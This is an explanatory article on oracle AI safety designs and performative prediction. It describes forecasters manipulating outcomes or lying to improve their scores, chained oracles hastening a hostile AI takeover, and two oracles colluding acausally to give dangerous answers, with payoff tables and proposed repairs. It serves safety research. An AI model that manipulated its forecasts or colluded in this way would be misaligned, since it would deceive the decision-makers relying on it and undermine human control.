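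This happens because a forecaster can improve its score by being more accurate or by making the outcome easier to predict. Slightly exaggerating a fixed-point forecast barely reduces its accuracy, since the square of a small error is tiny, but it can make the event noticeably more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper scoring rule without ties for the top score fails in some situations, even when there is exactly one fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring prediction is almost never a fixed point, apart from forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

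The size of the error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. With two possible outcomes and the quadratic score, if moving the forecast by one point moves the actual probability by at most 0.2 points, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most 10 percentage points. Special scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small, but the rewards for accuracy then vary absurdly. A human expert might earn millions for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the announced and actual probabilities was 0.100.

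These results assume a forecaster that knows how its predictions affect events and deliberately maximises its expected score. A system that treats the outcome as given and repeatedly adjusts its forecast to match can reach a fixed point instead. Armstrong's first oracle did this when it settled on 4, with a loss of 16. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a system could be safer because it doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal, but a self-consistent forecast can still be a bad one.

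Another approach is to predict what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If officials impose social distancing whenever a forecaster expects many infections, and distancing always works, a forecast of many infections will be wrong. A forecast of few will also be wrong, because officials then do nothing. But the conditional forecast "many without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever officials do.

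Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to lie, because nobody can check the forecast for the option not taken. In Hudson's hospital example, an honest forecaster reports a 90 per cent risk of death without extra care and 20 per cent with it. The hospital provides the care, and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the forecaster falsely reports a 95 per cent risk with care, the hospital withholds it. Only the honest forecast of 90 per cent without care is then scored, so the expected error drops to 0.09 and the lie goes undetected.

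Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't rule out such behaviour in general, and propose two remedies. The first rewards the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, who must put a value on outcomes and act on the forecast in a known way. The second estimates how unpredictable the outcomes were and corrects the score for it, so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering people towards a case that is easy to predict. This requires repeated observations of each option that people take.

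Hudson's remedy is to make two or more forecasters compete. They answer the same question, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. If the hospital chooses a more predictable option, everyone's score rises equally, so none gains an advantage. The hospital also acts on the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose one forecaster claims that 95 per cent would die with care while another honestly reports 20. The hospital provides the care, and the liar's expected squared error is 0.7225 against its rival's 0.16. If both lie, either can gain by telling the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the decision-maker takes the option she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities.

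Hudson also trained small networks to advise a simulated decision-maker with eight possible actions. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose but much less accurate across all eight, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it.

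The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one of them knows less about some options than about others, a better-informed rival can gain by steering the decision-maker towards the options where its advantage is largest. Hudson leaves relaxing this assumption to future work. The options must also be specific enough, because if a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecasters can still influence what she orders there.

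Competition between oracles doesn't remove the danger in Armstrong's ten-bit example either. Hudson's forecasters have nothing to gain jointly because their scores always add up to zero. Armstrong's two oracles collude for the reward they could collect after their release, which need not add up to zero.

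## The 2019 contest and Armstrong's later view of both designs

To keep the oracle safe, both designs prevent users from asking whatever they like or holding a long conversation with it. In July 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would be both safe and useful. He set aside $350 for the best question for each design and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entries closed on 31 August. After seeing some of them, he also asked entrants to say how long each episode would last and how to calculate the reward by the end of it.

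### The winning questions

Armstrong announced the winners on 17 June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. He thought the best ideas for the counterfactual oracle used it to speed up difficult human work by predicting what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. Wei Dai won the $350 for several suggestions of this kind.

One of them asks for the best posts that will appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. Suppose a user asks the oracle to write the ten best posts of the next three months. Usually no erasure occurs, so researchers read the oracle's posts at once and gain three months of work, and the oracle gets no reward. In the rare case of an erasure, the posts stay hidden and the researchers carry on as usual. After three months, a program compares the forum's ten highest-rated posts with the oracle's and rewards the oracle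 for similarity. The oracle therefore does best by writing what the researchers would have written without its help.

Dai thought this could greatly accelerate safety research while showing people only the sort of thing they would have written anyway. He also cautioned that the oracle might learn to fool the machine learning model that measures similarity, so a cruder measure could be safer. When another commenter asked what would happen if a different AI wrote some of the posts to manipulate people, Dai suggested using a private forum. He later extended the idea to newspapers and journals, but warned that the oracle can't learn to predict a disaster that would destroy its scoring system, so its silence about such a disaster might give users a false sense of security.

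Dai shared the $350 for the low-bandwidth oracle with a user called William_S, whose question is about a plan for building a safe AI. The person asking the oracle lists possible lines of criticism, spends a fixed time thinking about the oracle's choice and a random one, and compares the two as in the research-project example. A list of a few dozen criticisms would be short enough.

The design's safety depends on a short list of possible answers, but Dai's winning question needs a much longer one. It asks where to find evidence of the most serious crime now in progress or being planned. The oracle names a map coordinate and a place to look there, such as a basement. If investigators find enough evidence, they search the suspects more intrusively and reward the oracle according to how serious the crime is. Dividing the Earth's land into 100-metre squares gives about 15 billion locations, so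 naming one takes roughly 34 bits.

Two of the smaller prizes went to a proposal and a criticism of it. Evan Hubinger won $50 for a way to score a counterfactual oracle on hard questions. If the oracle's answer were erased, a person would answer the same question, consulting the oracle on smaller ones, and a program would compare the two answers. Dai worried that the oracle might answer the smaller questions in whatever way made the person's final answer easier to predict. Paul Christiano won $50 for criticising the proposal, and one of his objections applies to the whole contest. Entrants were reasoning from what earns a reward, but he wanted arguments about which systems training would find.

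Armstrong gave $25 each to a user called Gurkenglas, for suggesting that oracles could reveal how predictable history was, and to romeostevensit, for a thorough outline of the issues. He gave cousin_it $150, the largest of the smaller prizes, for finding a flaw.

### The bucket chain

Cousin_it's own entry revealed the flaw. If the oracle stayed silent, the user would spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message they could to their past self. The oracle would predict that message. A series of oracles could relay messages from further ahead, but cousin_it immediately called this a bad idea because a hostile future AI could also use the relay.

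Armstrong worked through the problem in a separate post. In his example, three oracles each predict a price two days ahead, and a hostile AI would take over on 10 June even if every oracle answered honestly.

- **9 June.** Oracle C predicts the price on 11 June. If an erasure hides its answer, the hostile AI still arrives on 10 June and controls the price the next day. It can make C's prediction come true, and will do so if C gave an answer that would have led readers to launch a hostile AI early. C now has a reason to give that answer. Usually there is no erasure, so people read it and the takeover happens on 9 June.
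- **8 June.** Oracle B predicts the price on 10 June. C will answer within that period, so B can expect a hostile AI on 9 June that is able to reward it in the same way. B's best answer brings the takeover forward to 8 June.
- **7 June.** Oracle A predicts the price on 9 June, and the same reasoning brings the takeover forward to 7 June.

This bucket chain depends on overlapping prediction periods, because each oracle optimizes only for what happens before its own reward arrives. If B's period ended before C answered, the chain would stop, because no hostile AI would exist in time to reward B.

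As Dai pointed out, the hostile AI must also have an unusual willingness to reward C after it has already taken over, when the reward gains it nothing in that world. The benefit goes to a hostile AI in the world where no erasure occurred and people read C's answer. Philosophers and decision theorists call this kind of choice counterfactual mugging, in which an agent accepts a loss for the sake of a situation that could have arisen but didn't. The oracle doesn't need this willingness, because it just gives the answer that it expects to earn the most reward.

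The chain can hasten a hostile AI but can't create one, because it depends on an AI that would have existed even if every oracle had been honest. Without that AI, nobody would reward the last oracle, so it would have no reason to mislead anyone, and neither would the oracles before it.

cousin_it concluded that people shouldn't use oracles that give long answers at all. Dai thought this went too far, since an oracle might still be the best option in some circumstances. After further discussion, cousin_it accepted a milder rule, under which everyone stops using oracles for N days whenever an oracle with an N-day prediction period has an erasure. This breaks the chain, although a hostile AI could still reach back one step.

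Armstrong proposed several remedies of his own. An oracle could predict what would happen if an erasure hid its answer and those of all other oracles answering during its prediction period. This would require defining which systems count as oracles, and if each answer had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of erasure, four oracles' answers would all be erased only once in a hundred million times. If an oracle predicted only a few minutes ahead, a hostile AI would have to take over the world and deliver the reward almost instantly. Oracle owners could also agree on a date that no prediction period may cover, which would protect every oracle used before that date as long as no hostile AI arose by then.

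Another remedy is a shutdown system that cancels the oracle's reward if a takeover seems imminent. Armstrong suggested combining it with rewards that shrink quickly over time. If an oracle earns rewards for a year and each month's reward is worth half the previous month's, an AI that takes over after six months controls less than 2 per cent of the total. A shutdown would cancel the whole year's reward, so Armstrong reasoned that even a small risk of one would outweigh anything the AI could offer the oracle.

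He wrote that the best solution would be to make sure no hostile AI ever arises, but then the oracles would have little to protect people from. He admitted that the other measures only reduce the risk and that there didn't seem to be a clean solution.

### Two oracles that can predict each other

A commenter then asked whether two oracles running at the same time could cooperate to create a hostile AI that would reward them both. In November 2019, Armstrong wrote that acausal cooperation, meaning cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other's choices, breaks both the counterfactual and the low-bandwidth designs. He said he had always known this in the back of his mind and that cousin_it had reminded him. Whether particular oracles would cooperate depends on their incentives, the precautions around them and how they make decisions.

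An agent following causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects, holding fixed everything the action doesn't cause. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A causal agent playing against an exact copy of itself betrays the copy because its choice can't affect the copy's.

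Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in copies of the agent and in other agents' predictions. Such an agent cooperates with its copy because the copy will make the same decision.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that the theory is wrong and explains why it has struggled to gain support among academic philosophers. Armstrong's argument requires only that somebody might build an oracle that reasons according to the theory, not that the theory is right.

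Suppose two counterfactual oracles, A and B, each have a 1 per cent chance of having their answer erased before anyone reads it. Each can give an honest answer or a dangerous one that leads its readers to create a hostile AI. A earns a reward only when its own answer is erased, but in 99 per cent of those cases people still read B's. If B's answer is dangerous, the resulting AI can arrange events so that A's dangerous answer earns the maximum reward.

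Now add some invented numbers. An honest answer earns 0.6 in an ordinary world, because even a good prediction is somewhat inaccurate, and a dangerous answer earns nothing there. If B's answer has created a hostile AI, A's dangerous answer earns 1 and its honest answer earns nothing. A's expected rewards after its own erasure are then:

| | B answers honestly | B gives the dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
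| A answers honestly | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| A gives the dangerous answer | 0 | 0.99 |

B's position is the same with the roles reversed. Both oracles earn more from two dangerous answers than from two honest ones, even though neither is rewarded when people read its own answer. When people read one oracle's dangerous answer, it raises the other's reward, so each gives a dangerous answer in exchange for the other doing the same.

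More generally, let G be what A gains from a dangerous answer if people read B's dangerous answer, and H what A loses by it if both answers stay hidden. With ε as B's erasure probability, A prefers to join in when

G > ε/(1 − ε) · H.

If ε is one in a hundred, the right-hand side is only about 1 per cent of H, so the condition will usually hold.

Building A as a causal oracle doesn't guarantee that it will avoid the dangerous answer. Armstrong thought two causal oracles wouldn't make such a deal, because neither can influence the other's answer, but the owner of A may have no control over B. If B is a functional reasoner, it can commit itself to the dangerous answer before A decides. A can read B's code and see that the commitment is real. It then has to choose between 0.006 and 0.99, and purely causal reasoning leads it to the dangerous answer. B makes the commitment because it can foresee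 this. Making A a functional reasoner doesn't help either, since both oracles would then be willing to make the deal.

### An oracle that refuses every deal

Armstrong's proposed repair combines the two theories. The oracle first assumes that it will give a harmless default answer, and that every copy or prediction of it will give the same one. It works out how the rest of the world, including the other oracle, would respond. Then it holds that world fixed and uses causal reasoning to choose its best answer.

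In the example, A begins by assuming that its own answer is the default one. B then has nothing to gain from a dangerous answer, so A concludes that B will be honest. If B is honest, A earns 0.6 for an honest answer and 0 for the dangerous one, so A answers honestly. If B can predict this reasoning, it has no reason to commit to the dangerous answer, because A won't give it too.

Armstrong sorted combinations of oracles as follows:

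| Setup | Armstrong's judgement |
|---|---|
| Oracles whose episodes don't overlap | Seems safe |
| Counterfactual oracles that are all causal | Seems safe |
| Counterfactual oracles that all have the repair, except one | Seems safe |
| A mixture of repaired and causal counterfactual oracles | Seems safe |
| The same combinations of low-bandwidth oracles, if they answer simultaneously and in isolation | Seems safe |
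| Functional oracles, alone or alongside causal ones | Could be dangerous |
| Low-bandwidth oracles that answer one after another | Could be dangerous |

Low-bandwidth oracles that answer in turn are unsafe whatever decision theory they use. As in the ten-bit example, one oracle can start something harmful and rely on the next to finish it, and even causal reasoners would do this.

Armstrong himself described the repair's drawbacks. The oracle acts on a false picture of the world, since it responds to what others would do if it gave the default answer. It can also be bluffed. If B always gives the dangerous answer, or if B's maker built it to do so, A will treat that as a fact and respond with a dangerous answer of its own. To avoid this, A would have to recognise that B's refusal to change its answer was a tactic.

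Armstrong also warned that causal reasoning is a bad way for an AI to make decisions in general. An agent that uses it betrays its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma and would try to design a successor that reasons differently, so its builders would have to prevent both training and the oracle itself from removing the causal reasoning. The oracle must also know which oracle it is. If it were unsure, even causal reasoning might lead it to choose the policy that was best for all its possible copies, which would bring the cooperation back.

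Ofer, who had questioned the oracle's short-term goals in an earlier discussion, asked how anyone could guarantee this, since a trained model receives only its input, and a distant superintelligence could be simulating the oracle and supplying the same input. Armstrong suggested telling the oracle to assign such possibilities zero probability. He thought this would deal with most superintelligences, but not one able to simulate the whole reachable universe. Ofer replied that the designers would have to build this assumption in from the start, because a simulation could include any instruction given in the question.

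Another commenter questioned the first step of the repair. A may assume that it will give the default answer, but B doesn't necessarily know this, and the deal fails only if B responds to it.

A further objection is to the claim that several causal oracles are safe. Even if each of two oracles only predicts a world without itself, and does no strategic reasoning, its prediction still includes the other's answer, so two dangerous answers can confirm each other. The same problem appears in the payoff table, where a causal oracle that expects the other to give the dangerous answer does best by giving it too. Causal reasoning stops the oracles from bargaining their way to that outcome, but they could still start there. The commenter proposed a solution similar to Armstrong's, in which each oracle would assume that its own procedure produces nothing, wherever it runs, before predicting the rest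 of the world.

### Armstrong's work since 2020

Armstrong's clearest later assessment of oracles is in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2021), which he co-wrote with Miller, Yampolskiy and others. They call the approach "only moderately promising" and expect it to work for a short time at best, but still think it deserves study because the stakes are enormous and giving an AI the right goals seems difficult.

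They propose training two chess advisers far stronger than the player they advise, one to help the player win and the other to make the player lose. The player wouldn't know which one was giving the advice. Experiments could then measure how likely the adviser must be to be friendly before its advice is worth considering. A threshold of 40 per cent would be less encouraging for the use of oracles than one of 20 per cent. They suggest that chess advisers could also provide a partial test of the counterfactual design, but the paper contains no experiments.

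A simpler game in the paper shows when a player could learn to trust an adviser. The player opens two doors, one at a time, with advice before each. One door hides a large prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. If the adviser is likely enough to be friendly, the player can follow the first suggestion and trust the second only if the first led to the large prize, since a hostile adviser would never give that away. This strategy fails if a door also hides a trap that goes off only when opened second and whose harm far outweighs the large prize. A hostile adviser would then give up the large prize to earn the player's trust, so good first advice no longer proves that the adviser is friendly.

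Armstrong does not appear to have published a later assessment of the counterfactual or low-bandwidth oracle. In February 2022 he and Rebecca Gorman launched Aligned AI, which the EA Forum's *Aligned AI* page describes as a benefit corporation that aims to reduce existential risk through value extrapolation. Value extrapolation means extending the values an AI has learned to situations its training didn't cover. Fortune (2023) traces the company to the pair's meeting while Gorman was living in San Francisco.

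His stated reasons for the move concern value extrapolation, not any failure of oracles. A reader of the announcement asked what had changed to make him think the problem was solvable. He replied that it felt central to AI alignment in a way that other approaches hadn't, so finding one error wouldn't make all the work useless. He and his colleagues had also developed some key concepts, which suggested to him that more progress was possible. Another reader complained that the announcement had left this explanation out.

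In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question session in March 2022, Armstrong gave the example of an AI that learns from videos of happy people. It might conclude that its task is to make people happy or to make more such videos, and the videos fit the second goal better. He wanted the AI to recognise that its trainers might have meant the first. Aligned AI described value extrapolation as "necessary and almost sufficient" for alignment. Explaining why they had chosen to start a business, Gorman said that Armstrong expected laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI to adopt good safety research, and that she had asked him about everybody else.

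He was more cautious about whether the method would work. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan, 2022), a podcast interview, he called extending concepts to new situations "the very center" of alignment, but said that no theory showed that it could be done or that it had to fail. He considered this mainly a question for experiments.

Armstrong has continued to write about manipulation and has also written about language models. The OECD's profile *Stuart Armstrong* includes a March 2023 article he co-wrote arguing that the European Union's AI Act needs to address manipulation that changes people's preferences. The forum page for Armstrong's *Aligned AI AMA* (2022) lists two later posts with Gorman on language models. *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* is about attempts to get around a chatbot's restrictions. *Go home GPT-4o, you’re drunk* treats emergent misalignment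 as a case of lowered inhibitions. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training makes a model misbehave much more widely.
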